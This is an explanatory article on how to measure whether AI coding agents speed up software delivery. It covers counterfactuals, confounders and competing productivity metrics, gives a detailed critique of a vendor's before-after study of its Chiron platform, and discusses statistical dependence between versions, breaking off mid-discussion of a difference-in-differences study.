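# Measuring whether AI coding agents speed up software delivery: before-after comparisons and randomised experiments

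## What a productivity estimate measures

A coding agent is an AI system that uses a large language model, running in a loop with a set of tools, to carry out multi-step programming work with limited human direction. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), the model reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Earlier assistants completed the line a developer was typing or wrote a single function from a description. An agent can start from a bug report and return a finished change, usually as a pull request, which a reviewer can accept and merge into the codebase. Agents are already common in public projects. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests by five leading agents within six months.

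Published estimates of how AI coding agents affect productivity range from a slowdown to very large gains. Part of that spread reflects real differences between tools, tasks and people. Much of the rest comes from differences in what each study counts as output and what it compares that output with.

### Ten weeks before, six weeks after

Suppose a team spends ten weeks building a booking system, then adopts a coding agent and ships its next product in six. The agent saved four weeks only if the second product would also have taken ten weeks without it. If that product would have taken eight weeks, the agent saved two, and if six, it saved none. The time the same work would have taken without the agent is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because the team built the second product only once, with the agent.

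The two products may differ for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Perhaps the second was smaller, or reused the login and payment code from the first, or an experienced engineer joined in between. Each of these is a confounder, something other than the agent that changed at the same time and affects the outcome. Confounders can also hide a benefit. If the second product was harder and would have taken twelve weeks without the agent, the agent saved six. The effect of a confounder can be large. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) reports that pull requests per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20% in the first two months of compulsory remote work in early 2020, years before coding agents went on sale. If Microsoft had introduced a new programming tool that spring, anyone relying on a simple before-after chart would have attributed the increase to the tool.

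Comparing teams over the same six weeks controls for changes that affected every team, but it introduces selection bias, the distortion that arises when adopters of a tool differ from non-adopters. Teams that volunteer may be more motivated or have tidier code. Selection bias can also arise from how developers assign tasks. If they give the agent only the tasks it does well and do the awkward ones themselves, the agent's tasks will look quick whether or not it sped them up.

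Randomisation deals with both problems. The company could list forty coming projects and toss a coin for each to decide whether the team may use the agent. Neither a project's difficulty nor its team's enthusiasm can influence the coin, so differences between the two groups tend to even out as the number of projects grows. With only two projects, a coin toss helps very little because one project will still be harder than the other.

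### Ratio, reduction and speedup

The duration ratio is the time with agents divided by the time without. If the booking team would have taken ten weeks without agents, its ratio is 6/10 = 0.6. Two other common figures are the time reduction, which is 1 minus the ratio (here 40%), and the speedup, which is 1 divided by the ratio (here about 1.67).

| Duration ratio | Time taken | Speed |
|---|---|---|
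| 0.25 | 75% less | 4 times as fast |
| 0.50 | 50% less | 2 times as fast |
| 0.60 | 40% less | 1.67 times as fast |
| 1.19 | 19% more | 0.84 times as fast (16% slower) |
| 1.23 | 23% more | 0.81 times as fast (19% slower) |

The last two rows show why "19% longer" and "19% slower" are different results. A task that takes 19% longer proceeds at 1/1.19, or 84%, of the original speed, while a developer who works 19% slower, at 81% of the original speed, needs 23% more time. The difference between the two measures is wider for large effects. Work that takes 75% less time is done 4 times as fast, and work that takes 90% less time is done 10 times as fast.

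Houck and colleagues illustrate this confusion with the finding, from some studies, that AI assistants cut the time for certain coding tasks by up to 56%. Managers hear "56% faster" and expect to ship about 50% more. Their figure is too low for those tasks, since 56% less time, taken at face value, means working 2.3 times as fast. But it is much too high for the whole job, because writing new code fills only about 15% of an average developer's day. Cutting that time by 56% saves 8% of the day, a speedup of 1.09. Even if the same cut applied to testing and debugging, which bring the share to between 25% and 30%, the speedup would be about 1.2.

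### From the keyboard to the customer

Lines of code are the easiest output to count, but the count doesn't show whether anybody needed the code, and a developer who replaces a thousand clumsy lines with a hundred good ones scores poorly. Agents also tend to inflate the count. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared the code that ten developers wrote with and without AI in a METR experiment from early 2025. With AI allowed, they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Some extra code is duplication. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), based on interviews with 20 people who build such agents, records a case in which the same thousand lines appeared in two places, next to a function that nothing called. At another participant's organisation, AI-generated code went from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million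 a month, a 45-fold rise in the annual rate. The participant believed the tool was doing something useful but could not estimate its value in pounds.

A commit is a saved change to the code, and the number of commits depends on how finely a developer or tool divides the work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests by OpenAI's Codex contain significantly fewer commits on average than comparable human ones, so a team that moved to Codex could appear to slow down while doing the same work. An agent that commits after every small edit would have the opposite effect. Counting lines instead of commits can also change the result substantially. For one group of repositories that adopted agents, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) estimated a 77% rise in lines added and a 36% rise in commits.

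A merged pull request has at least passed review. But it can contain anything from a corrected typo to a new payment system, and splitting one change into three pull requests triples the count. Acceptance is also less informative when reviewers cannot keep up. One participant in the practitioner study said that weekly commits had grown from a few hundred lines to ten or twenty thousand, and that people had begun to give up on reading them.

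Time per task measures how long a fixed piece of work takes, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know. It misses work done later or by other people, such as the hours a reviewer spends, or repairs the next month to code that a developer accepted without understanding it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* calls this later repair work comprehension debt. The result also depends heavily on whether a study measures working hours or elapsed time. If an agent runs for three hours while the developer does something else, the task may take only ten minutes of human attention.

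Many studies ask developers about their productivity instead of timing their work. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, surveyed 57 people at a technology company. Of these, 88% perceived a productivity gain, and 44 put it at 25% or more. Such answers are good evidence of how people feel about a tool, but developers can be wrong even about whether it made them faster or slower.

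Project duration includes specification, review, testing and waiting, so a team cannot shorten it just by typing faster. Shipping fewer features, adding staff or leaving defects until after launch can also shorten it. Measuring from when coding starts leaves out months of planning. A company finishes few projects in a year, so the peculiarities of each one strongly affect the results.

Resolved issues are closed entries in a project's list of bugs and requests. Somebody asked for each one, so the count is tied to a need. But an agent may close the trivial entries and leave the hard ones, and if it also searches the code and files issues, it adds more trivial entries to close. A closed issue may also reopen a week later.

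Released features reach the customer, but each company decides what counts as one feature, and customers may ignore what it releases. To measure delivery, *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends the DORA metrics, which track how long a change takes to reach users, how often the team deploys, what share of changes fail and how quickly service recovers. Microsoft's system, which Houck and colleagues describe, measures the time from the first planning step to delivery to the customer, and checks quality by dividing the number of pull requests by the number of incidents. This ratio is a weaker check when agents are involved, because twice as many small pull requests with the same number of incidents would double the score without the software becoming more reliable.

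Measures close to the customer are harder to inflate, but they are scarcer and more affected by everything else that happens in a company. Researchers therefore often measure code output instead, which tends to increase more than the amount of finished software.

### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published the highest activity figure so far in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before offering shares to the public. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributions in September. Anthropic did not specify whether a contribution is a line, an edit or a set of edits, or how much of the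 generated code goes into production without human rework.

The figure compares the volume of Anthropic's output with its own past volume. It does not mean that an engineer delivers 45 times as much working software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-generated code, concludes that the largest claims about AI coding, including Google's statements about the share of its code that AI writes, likewise describe output volume or displaced work, not value per unit of developer time.

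Kwa tried to estimate the productivity gain from an earlier Anthropic figure, an eightfold rise in code by the second quarter of 2026. The Decoder had reported that figure with the warning that the real gain was unclear. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, then in a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas) total output grows by the square root of the growth in code. Eight times as much code therefore gives about 2.8 times the output. This assumes that a new line is worth as much as an old one. If AI code is 1.83 times as wordy, and AI helps less with the code that matters most, the estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's central guess is 2.5.

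Another unknown is how well extra code can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work. At a factor of 8, this hardly matters, by mathematical coincidence. Kwa's productivity estimate ranges only from 2.75 to 2.91 as the elasticity of substitution varies from 0.5 to 2. At a factor of 45, the same equations give a much wider range, from 3.7 to 12, before any discount for wordiness.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of a real increase in output at Anthropic in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They followed the same employees over time and found that these employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so changes in staff cannot fully explain the increase. They also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

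### 187 ways to measure productivity

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants. Of these, 27 set out to study productivity, and 18 covered related outcomes such as satisfaction. The review found 187 distinct markers, its term for any measure or question that a study uses to capture productivity or something close to it. A typical paper used five markers.

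Studies often use the same term for different measurements. Researchers have recorded task completion time in seconds, in hours, as a percentage change and as agreement with a statement on a scale. Some measure the time until a pull request is approved, others until it is merged, which may be later. Wittig and colleagues concluded that such results can usually be compared only by direction, and they did not calculate an average effect. For example, a 30% increase in merged pull requests is not equivalent to a 30% reduction in time per task. The time reduction would allow 43% more tasks in the same hours, and a task does not necessarily correspond to one pull request.

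Results based on developers' perceptions were also more often positive (71%) than those based on objective data (55%), so a count of favourable studies partly reflects how often researchers chose to ask people. Of the 27 productivity papers, 12 discussed no confounders, and a single paper supplied 21 of the 44 confounders that the reviewers could list.

### Chance and the choice of comparison

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Kwa's interval for lines of code, based on ten developers, runs from about a fifth more code with AI to more than two and a half times as much.

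A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect and the assumptions of the statistical test held. A p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 means that chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large. It doesn't measure the probability that the tool works or the size of the benefit.

Both calculations depend on assumptions about the data. Wittig and colleagues obtained a p-value below 0.05 for the gap between perceived and objective results, but called the test exploratory because many of the results came from the same papers and so were not independent. Neither calculation corrects for a bad comparison. If the booking team's second product was easier, repeating the measurement on fifty equally mismatched pairs would give a narrow interval around the wrong number. Only a sound counterfactual can prevent that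 error, and each kind of evidence gets its counterfactual from a different source.

| Kind of evidence | What stands in for the counterfactual | Typical source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Before-after comparison | The organisation's own earlier results | Other changes over the same period |
| Estimated or recalled baseline | Somebody's judgement of what the work would have taken | Faulty memory or guesswork |
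| Comparison with colleagues | People in the same company without the tool | Selection of who adopts |
| Difference-in-differences | The change over the same period among those who have not adopted | Adopters were already on a different path |
| Experiment that randomises tasks | Tasks that chance assigned to work without the tool | Unusual tasks or participants |
| Experiment that randomises people or teams | People or teams that chance left without the tool, or gave it later | People ignore the tool, or get it elsewhere |

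## A before-after study of three projects and five ways of delivering them

*Orchestrating Human-AI Software Delivery* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) is a before-after study of Chiron, a platform that coordinates people and AI agents through a software project. Armesto and Kolb are executives of Taller Technologies, which developed Chiron. They report that three projects took a combined 36.0 weeks by traditional methods and 9.3 weeks with the latest version of the platform, a duration ratio of 0.258, or a speedup of almost four times. The study is small and the paper gives the figures behind every total, so readers can check how much of the result rests on measurement and how much on assumptions.

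### Three projects and fifteen cells

All three projects modernised existing systems. The first migrated a banking application of about 30,000 lines of COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. The second modernised ACAS, an accounting system of about 400,000 lines, and the third modernised a mortgage application of about 30,000 lines.

The study gives results for each of the three projects under a traditional baseline and four successive versions of the platform, V1 to V4, which makes fifteen project-version cells. In V1, agents already analysed the old system, wrote documentation, drew up the backlog (the list of tasks to do) and carried out tasks by themselves. V3 and V4 added checks against acceptance criteria (written conditions that a finished feature must meet), review of changes inside the code repository, and a planned division of work between people and agents.

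Armesto and Kolb report how long analysis, planning, implementation and validation took in each cell. They left out the deployment stage because records of it were inconsistent across versions. They also report the number of tasks in the backlog, the number of issues that reached validation, and the first-release coverage, which is the share of first-release requirements that were complete and accepted at handoff.

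| Project | Version | Weeks | Tasks | Issues at validation | First-release coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Baseline | 10.0 | 400 | 35 | 80% |
| Bank | V1 | 7.4 | 800 | 80 | 55% |
| Bank | V4 | 2.4 | 800 | 20 | 90% |
| ACAS | Baseline | 20.0 | 2,500 | 200 | 75% |
| ACAS | V1 | 16.5 | 4,500 | 380 | 50% |
| ACAS | V4 | 4.9 | 4,500 | 90 | 90% |
| Mortgage | Baseline | 6.0 | 300 | 22 | 90% |
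| Mortgage | V1 | 4.7 | 550 | 45 | 70% |
| Mortgage | V4 | 2.0 | 550 | 12 | 95% |
| All three | Baseline | 36.0 | 3,200 | 257 | 77.0% |
| All three | V1 | 28.6 | 5,850 | 505 | 52.6% |
| All three | V4 | 9.3 | 5,850 | 122 | 90.5% |

The weeks in the last three rows are summed over projects, so they are not elapsed calendar time. The combined coverage weights each project by its number of tasks, so ACAS carries more than three quarters of the weight. Armesto and Kolb chose not to run significance tests on these data, but they show that the duration ratio stays between 0.243 and 0.275 whichever project they leave out.

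Adding up the published stage durations shows where the time went.

| Stage (weeks, all three projects) | Baseline | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 8.5 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Planning | 6.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Implementation | 14.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Validation | 7.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Total | 36.0 | 28.6 | 26.4 | 13.8 | 9.3 |

Analysis and planning accounted for 12.3 weeks of the 26.7-week difference between V4 and the baseline, and implementation accounted for 10.2. A study that timed only coding would have missed most of the difference.

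V1 took 11.9 fewer weeks than the baseline in the first three stages, but its validation took 4.5 weeks (60%) longer. V2 barely changed this. The largest improvement came between V2 and V3, when the total fell by 12.6 weeks, 7.5 of them in validation.

### Person-days from assumed teams

The durations, tasks, issues and coverage are what Armesto and Kolb class as observed. They also report that effort fell from 1,080 to 232.5 person-days, a 78% reduction, but nobody logged those days. They come from a formula:

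person-days = 5 working days × people on the team × weeks

Armesto and Kolb assume six full-time people for the baseline and five for every version of Chiron. The baseline is therefore 5 × 6 × 36.0 = 1,080, and V4 is 5 × 5 × 9.3 = 232.5. In the baseline, the same six people staff both the large accounting system and the small mortgage application from the first day to the last. The formula would not account for an additional specialist joining a V4 project for a week, or for half of the traditional team waiting for answers from the customer.

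A second formula measures effort in senior equivalents, counting a junior developer as a fraction of a senior one. The traditional team of six counts as six seniors, and the Chiron team of five counts as three. With each junior counted as half a senior, the Chiron team would have one senior and four juniors. Senior-equivalent effort falls from 1,080 days to 139.5, or by 87%.

The weight of one half is a guess, so Armesto and Kolb tested other values and found that the conclusion did not depend on it. Under the formula, V4 needs 93 senior-equivalent days if a junior counts as a quarter of a senior and 186 if a junior counts as three quarters. If juniors and seniors count the same, it needs 232.5, which is the number of person-days. The reduction ranges from 91% down to 78%.

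This sensitivity test varies how much a junior is worth but keeps the make-up of the teams fixed. If the V4 projects had needed six seniors, effort would have been 279 days and the reduction 74%, the same as the reduction in weeks. Any reduction beyond 74% comes from assuming a smaller and more junior team. The effort figures can help a manager estimate what such a team would cost, but they aren't separate evidence that the platform works.

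### More tasks, fewer issues per task

The study's main quality measure is the number of issues at validation per 100 tasks, which fell by 74%, from 8.03 in the baseline to 2.09 in V4. The total number of issues fell by about 53% (recalculated from the published tables), from 257 to 122. The percentages differ because the number of recorded tasks rose from 3,200 to 5,850 while the projects stayed the same.

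Splitting tasks improves this measure without improving the software, just as splitting pull requests improves Microsoft's ratio of pull requests to incidents. If a team with 100 tasks and ten issues cuts every task in two, its rate drops from ten issues per 100 tasks to five. Work for agents tends to be split this way because they work from finer instructions than people need. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that Chiron's backlogs are more granular than traditional ones and that a task in one version may not be equivalent to a task in another.

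The distortion is greater for V1. Issues at validation almost doubled, from 257 to 505, but the rate per 100 tasks rose only 7%, from 8.03 to 8.63. Counting tasks also overstates the gain in speed. The baseline completed about 89 tasks a week and V4 about 629, a sevenfold increase, but V4 delivered the projects only 3.9 times as fast.

The raw count covers only issues that reached validation, and V4 included a review step that caught some earlier. According to Armesto and Kolb's approximate figures, V4 had 251 issues before that review, of which 122 reached validation. V3 had 245 issues at validation and took 50% longer than V4. So the agents in V4 do not seem to have produced cleaner code than those in V3. The reviewers, human or automated, caught about half of the issues before validation, which left less work for whoever did the validation. The number of issues the traditional teams caught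 in their own reviews before validation is unknown, so V4's 251 cannot be compared directly with the baseline's 257. The study also did not count defects that customers found after release.

### The time for a complete release

V1 reduced the total from 36.0 weeks to 28.6, an apparent saving of 21%, but it delivered only about half of the requirements for the first release, compared with 77% in the baseline.

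One rough correction is to divide the weeks by the coverage, which estimates how long a complete release would have taken at the same pace. This calculation is not in the paper. It gives about 46.8 weeks for the baseline, 54.4 for V1, 45.9 for V2, 16.6 for V3 and 10.3 for V4. After the correction, V1 takes 16% longer than the baseline instead of appearing to save time, and V2 takes roughly as long as the baseline. Dividing project by project and then adding up gives similar totals of 45.8 weeks for the baseline, 53.2 for V1 and 10.2 for V4.

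The correction assumes that the missing requirements would have taken as long, on average, as the finished ones. Teams often postpone the difficult parts, and if they did so here, V1 would look even worse. If the missing parts were small finishing touches, V1 might have been slightly faster than the baseline. V4's advantage does not depend on this assumption, since V4 covered more of the requirements than the baseline did and took about a quarter of the time.

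### How one bank migration could happen five times

The study reports five results for each project, although a company normally migrates a banking application only once. Armesto and Kolb do not explain how one project came to be delivered in five ways. They describe the durations as measured, but they also write that they compiled the data afterwards from engineering records and practitioners' recollections, and that no table shows which source was used for each figure.

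Taller may have actually redone the work with each version. This is easy to imagine for ACAS, because Coen maintains an open-source COBOL accounting system of the same name, about 500,000 lines long. Armesto and Kolb do not say whether theirs is the same system, but if it is, a vendor could modernise it repeatedly without a customer waiting for the result.

If teams actually repeated the work, the durations would be real, but they would also reflect a large learning effect. By the fifth attempt, a team would know the old code, the awkward business rules and the mistakes to avoid. It might also have the previous attempt's analysis documents, which would help to explain why analysis shrank from 8.5 weeks to 1.2. Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus pointed out in *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering* (2009) that even a team that carried out several identical projects would gain experience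 from one to the next.

Using a new team each time would avoid that problem, but differences between teams would then affect the results. Anda and her colleagues had four Norwegian companies independently build the same system from one specification, and Sjøberg (2016) reports that the price varied by a factor of six. But the time the companies took varied less than most of the other outcomes, so a fourfold difference in duration that recurred across projects would be hard to explain by differences between teams alone.

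The other possibility is that some cells are reconstructions. Staff might have delivered part of a project with V2 and scaled the result up, or estimated what V2 would have needed. The recorded task counts are some evidence for this, because they are identical in all four Chiron versions of each project: 800 for the bank, 4,500 for ACAS and 550 for the mortgage application. Four separate rounds of planning would be unlikely to produce the same number every time. The teams may have reused a single backlog, or somebody may have counted the tasks once and entered the figure four times.

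The agreement between the projects is weaker evidence if some of the figures were reconstructed. V4's duration ratio is 0.24 for the bank, 0.245 for ACAS and 0.33 for the mortgage application. Three separate measurements would support each other, but if one experienced manager estimated the missing cells, the ratios may all reflect that manager's belief that V4 takes about a quarter of the time. The table's fifteen cells would then contain far fewer than fifteen independent data points.

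### Better models in the same months

Even if every cell were measured perfectly, the measurements would not show what caused the improvement. Campbell and Stanley, whose *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* is a classic guide to such problems, use the design with one group measured before and after a change as their "bad example". They think it is worth using only when nothing better is possible. Their first objection, which they call history, is that other events between the two measurements may have caused the difference. In a classroom study from 1940, students' attitudes shifted after they read Nazi propaganda, but France had fallen while they were reading it. *How to study improvement interventions*, an overview of methods for health care, extends the objection to trends that were already under way.

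For coding agents, the obvious trend is that the underlying models are improving. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an agent is likely to complete half the time. In the twelve months before the Chiron study appeared in March 2026, METR added results for more than fifteen models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models from 2024 and 2025, *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months.

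If a year passed between V1 and V4, the models available at the end could handle tasks three to ten times as long as the models at the start could. V1 might therefore have done much better with newer models. Nobody can subtract the models' contribution from Chiron's result, though, because projects do not speed up in proportion to the length of task a model can handle.

Unlike the Chiron study, *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) kept the model the same. It tested three successive releases of a coding platform's harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and context. Each release attempted the same 43 tasks from projects at Alibaba. The average score for meeting the requirements rose from 59.4 to 63.0 out of 100, and each release fully completed only one task. In the company's actual operations, the average time to deliver a requirement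 fell 54%, from 30.36 days in February to 14.03 in August.

The fixed test suggests that the improvements to the harness had a modest effect. The two results measure different things, one completeness and the other time. The company had also not yet deployed the platform in February, so the operational figure includes the effect of introducing it. Still, Liu and colleagues measured how much a new release added with the model held constant, and no such figure exists for Chiron.

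### Learning, memory and selection

Teams also improve with practice. Campbell and Stanley distinguish changes that come with the passage of time from the effect of having taken a test before, which can raise a newcomer's IQ score by three to five points. Both could apply here. Some of what Taller's staff learned would benefit later customers, such as how to write a good instruction for an agent or when to distrust its output. That could reasonably count as part of the platform's effect once a company is used to it. Knowledge of the bank's own code would not carry over to the next bank, so it does not belong in the estimate.

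Practitioners' memories are a separate source of error. People who remember a traditional project as long and painful may add a week to it, particularly after a much quicker one. If the older cells rest on memory and the newer ones on automatic records, the method of measurement changed along with the method of delivery. Coverage has a similar weakness, because somebody has to decide whether a requirement is complete, and standards can shift. For essays graded at two different times, Campbell and Stanley suggest shuffling the papers and hiding from the graders which came first. An outsider could have judged the releases the same way, without knowing which version produced them, but Armesto and Kolb state that there was no blinded assessment or external audit.

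All three projects come from one company and rebuilt existing software, so even an accurate ratio of 0.258 might not apply to other kinds of development. An agent rebuilding a program can use the old one to see what the new one has to do, which is a much clearer target than a customer's first idea for a new product. And if Taller picked these three because they had gone well, its average project would show a smaller gain.

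Selection also leads to regression to the mean, which is harder to notice. An unusually bad result is partly bad luck, and the next result will probably be closer to normal whatever anyone does. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* describes a service for older people whose hospital use fell after they joined. Some patients may have joined just after a health crisis and would have needed less hospital care afterwards anyway.

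Regression to the mean could also have contributed here if the company chose projects whose traditional delivery had gone exceptionally badly. This explanation is less convincing than better models or learning, because bad luck would have had to roughly quadruple the baseline of two projects and triple that of the third to produce the whole result. Regression to the mean may matter more for V1, whose coverage of 50% to 70% was unusually low and would probably have recovered somewhat even without a new version.

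### The vendor's interest

Trade coverage by HRTech Edge names Kolb as Taller's chief executive and Armesto as its chief technology officer. Taller's website presents Chiron as the delivery platform for its "hybrid" engineering teams, so the company earns money when customers believe that Chiron works. Taller's page on a related product, *Echo for Agentic Development*, advertises productivity gains of up to ten times and training that turns junior developers into "AI operators". The study's staffing model of one senior and four juniors closely resembles the service Taller offers.

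Armesto and Kolb disclose the conflict of interest and ask readers to treat their paper as an industrial field report. Their figure of roughly four times is well below the advertised ten. They also published results that were bad for their own platform, including that V1 produced more issues and shipped less than the traditional method.

That candour counts in their favour, although the poor V1 results also partly serve their interest. Taller sells a managed workflow, and the paper's thesis is that agents achieve the most inside such a workflow, so a weak V1 supports it. The conflict of interest doesn't show that any number is wrong. It matters because the study relied on many judgement calls, such as which projects to include, how to fill gaps in the records and when a requirement was complete, and the same interested people made all of them.

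### V4 against V1

Armesto and Kolb consider the comparison between V1 and V4 more reliable than the one with the traditional baseline. Total time fell by 67.5%, from 28.6 weeks with V1 to 9.3 with V4. They assume the same team for both versions, five people equivalent to three seniors, so modelled effort falls by the same percentage and the staffing assumptions can't inflate the result.

The comparison also appears to avoid the change in task size, since both versions are recorded as having 5,850 tasks. The number of issues and the rate per 100 tasks therefore both fall by 75.8%. The comparison excludes the traditional projects, whose records may be the oldest and the most dependent on memory. Coverage rises by 37.9 percentage points, so V4 did not gain its speed by delivering less.

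Comparing V4 with V1 doesn't remove the effects of better models or of what the teams learned between the two versions. It also leaves the uncertainty about where the cells came from. V1 is a weak baseline too, because after the correction for coverage it was slower than working without agents. Knowing how much faster V4 was than V1 wouldn't help a company choose between V4 and its traditional method. The comparison addresses the narrower question of whether the way a company organises its agents makes a difference.

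### What Armesto and Kolb conclude

The study's strongest conclusion is deliberately descriptive. Across three projects in one organisation, the later versions were associated with shorter delivery, fewer issues at validation and higher coverage. The study rejects the claim that orchestration alone caused these gains, because models, prompts, working habits and operators' skill may all have changed between versions. It attributes the improvement to the delivery system as a whole.

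Taken in that sense, the finding is credible and useful. The differences are large and appear in all three projects. V4 also improved both speed and coverage, whereas a team that was cutting corners would have lost coverage as it sped up. The early versions show that a company can halve its analysis time and write code faster but still lose much of the benefit in validation, so measuring only the first stages would miss that loss.

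The paper also offers the results as support for its thesis about orchestrated workflows. They do give it some support, because the biggest improvement came with V3, the first version with the additional checks, and it came mainly in validation, where one would expect such checks to help. But a better model would also write code that passes validation more quickly, so if Taller switched to one at about the same time, the stage durations would look much the same.

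To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give teams new projects of similar difficulty and the same model, with some teams using V1's workflow and others V4's. A third group working without agents would provide the missing counterfactual for the fourfold speedup.

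## Dependence between versions and the case against significance tests

All four versions of Chiron finished all three projects faster than the traditional baseline. If these twelve comparisons were independent tosses of a fair coin, all twelve would go the same way only about once in 2,000 tries (p = 0.0005). Armesto and Kolb left out significance tests because the dataset is small, retrospective and serially dependent (each version resembles or influences the next).

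### Twelve wins from three projects

The coin-toss figure is wrong because the twelve results are not independent. All four agent results for the bank share one baseline of ten weeks. If the baseline project took eight weeks and somebody misremembered it as ten, all four comparisons are too favourable.

Each version also builds on the code, staff and lessons of earlier ones. V1 and V2 have identical validation times in every project (three weeks for the bank, seven for the accounting system and two for the mortgage application), so V2 is closer to a repeat measurement of V1 than to a new trial.

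The projects' total times also moved together, falling by 9%, 7% and 6% from V1 to V2 and by 42%, 52% and 41% from V2 to V3. A real improvement in the platform would produce this pattern, but so would anything else that affected all three projects in the same months, such as a better model.

Ecologists call the mistake of counting such results separately pseudoreplication. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*, a guide to trials of genetically modified plants, quotes Hurlbert's definition of it as testing for treatment effects when the treatments are not replicated or the replicates are not independent. Sampling a similar location again in another season can be enough to make this error. According to *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020), more than half of the published experiments in some fields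 of biology contain it.

The same problem exists in other studies of coding agents. In *One Developer Is All You Need*, Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues (2026) followed one engineer at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco working with four AI agents. Output per hour, measured in the bank's own complexity points, rose 5.4-fold over three work periods of three weeks each. But work in the second and third periods reused specifications from the first, and shifted towards tasks that score more points. The three figures describe one engineer on one project, and Vilas Boas and colleagues also applied no statistical tests.

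### Five versions, 1.4 independent results

The cost of serial dependence can be calculated. Suppose each version's result contains some random error, such as a bad month or a careless record, with variance σ². The average of n independent results has variance σ²/n. Under first-order serial correlation, neighbouring errors have correlation ρ, errors two versions apart have correlation ρ², and so on. The variance of the average is then

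(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 × the sum, for k from 1 to n − 1, of (1 − k/n) × ρᵏ]

With five versions and a correlation of 0.8, the bracket is 1 + 2 × (0.640 + 0.384 + 0.205 + 0.082) = 3.62. The average is as uncertain as one based on about 1.4 independent results (5/3.62).

| Correlation between neighbouring versions | Independent results that five versions are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 |
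| 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 1.1 |

The value of 0.8 is an illustration. Nobody can estimate the correlation usefully from five versions, particularly when the versions are also improving.

Dependence doesn't damage every comparison, because error shared by two neighbouring versions cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.8, the difference between neighbours has a variance of 0.4σ², compared with 2σ² for independent results. Serial correlation alone therefore doesn't cast doubt on the gap between V4 and the baseline, but it is a reason not to count V1, V2 and V3 as further confirmations that agents save time.

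### Errors that all the projects share

Running more projects under each version would seem to be the obvious cure. It helps only with the part of the error that differs between projects:

variance of a version's average = shared version component + project component / number of projects

The shared component includes everything that affected all the projects under one version, such as the model available that month, a company reorganisation or a change in how staff kept records. Suppose both components have a variance of 0.09 on a logarithmic scale, so that a typical shock makes a project about 35% longer or 26% shorter. The variance of a version's average is then 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12 with three projects, 0.093 with thirty and 0.0903 with three hundred. It never falls below 0.09 because adding projects doesn't reduce the shared component.

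The Chiron data also do not show how large the shared component is. If a better model had cut all three durations by a third, the three duration ratios would be just as close together, in proportion. Agreement between the projects therefore shows only that the project component is small.

Economists meet this problem when they study a law that only one or two states have passed. Conley and Taber (2011), in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, discuss Card and Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage in New Jersey, which compared fast-food employment there and in eastern Pennsylvania. If each state has its own shocks, the usual calculation of uncertainty is inappropriate, however many restaurants the researchers survey. Conley and Taber show that the estimated effect equals the true effect plus noise from the few places that changed their policy.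 Adding more places that kept their policy does not reduce that noise.

*Inference with Difference-in-Differences and Other Panel Data* (Donald and Lang, 2007) develops a test for studies with few groups. As *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes it, the threshold for significance comes from a t-distribution with J − 2 degrees of freedom, where J is the number of groups with separate shocks. If all projects under one version share a shock, the comparison of V4 with the baseline has two groups and zero degrees of freedom, so no test is possible. Using all five versions would give three degrees of freedom, but only if their shocks were independent, which serial dependence makes unlikely.

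Conley and Taber's method for studies with many untreated groups uses the variation among those groups to estimate how much results move for reasons unrelated to the policy. With one treated group, the method needs about twenty untreated groups to give a p-value below 0.05, according to *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025). The Chiron study cannot use this method because it has no projects that ran without agents while the versions were changing.

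### Laws that nobody passed

Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, measured how badly standard tests can fail when researchers ignore these problems. They took 21 years of survey data on American women's wages, picked 25 of the 50 states and a year at random, and pretended those states had passed a law that year. They then tested whether the imaginary law had affected wages, and repeated this hundreds of times with new draws. A sound test at the 5% level should find an effect in about 5% of the draws.

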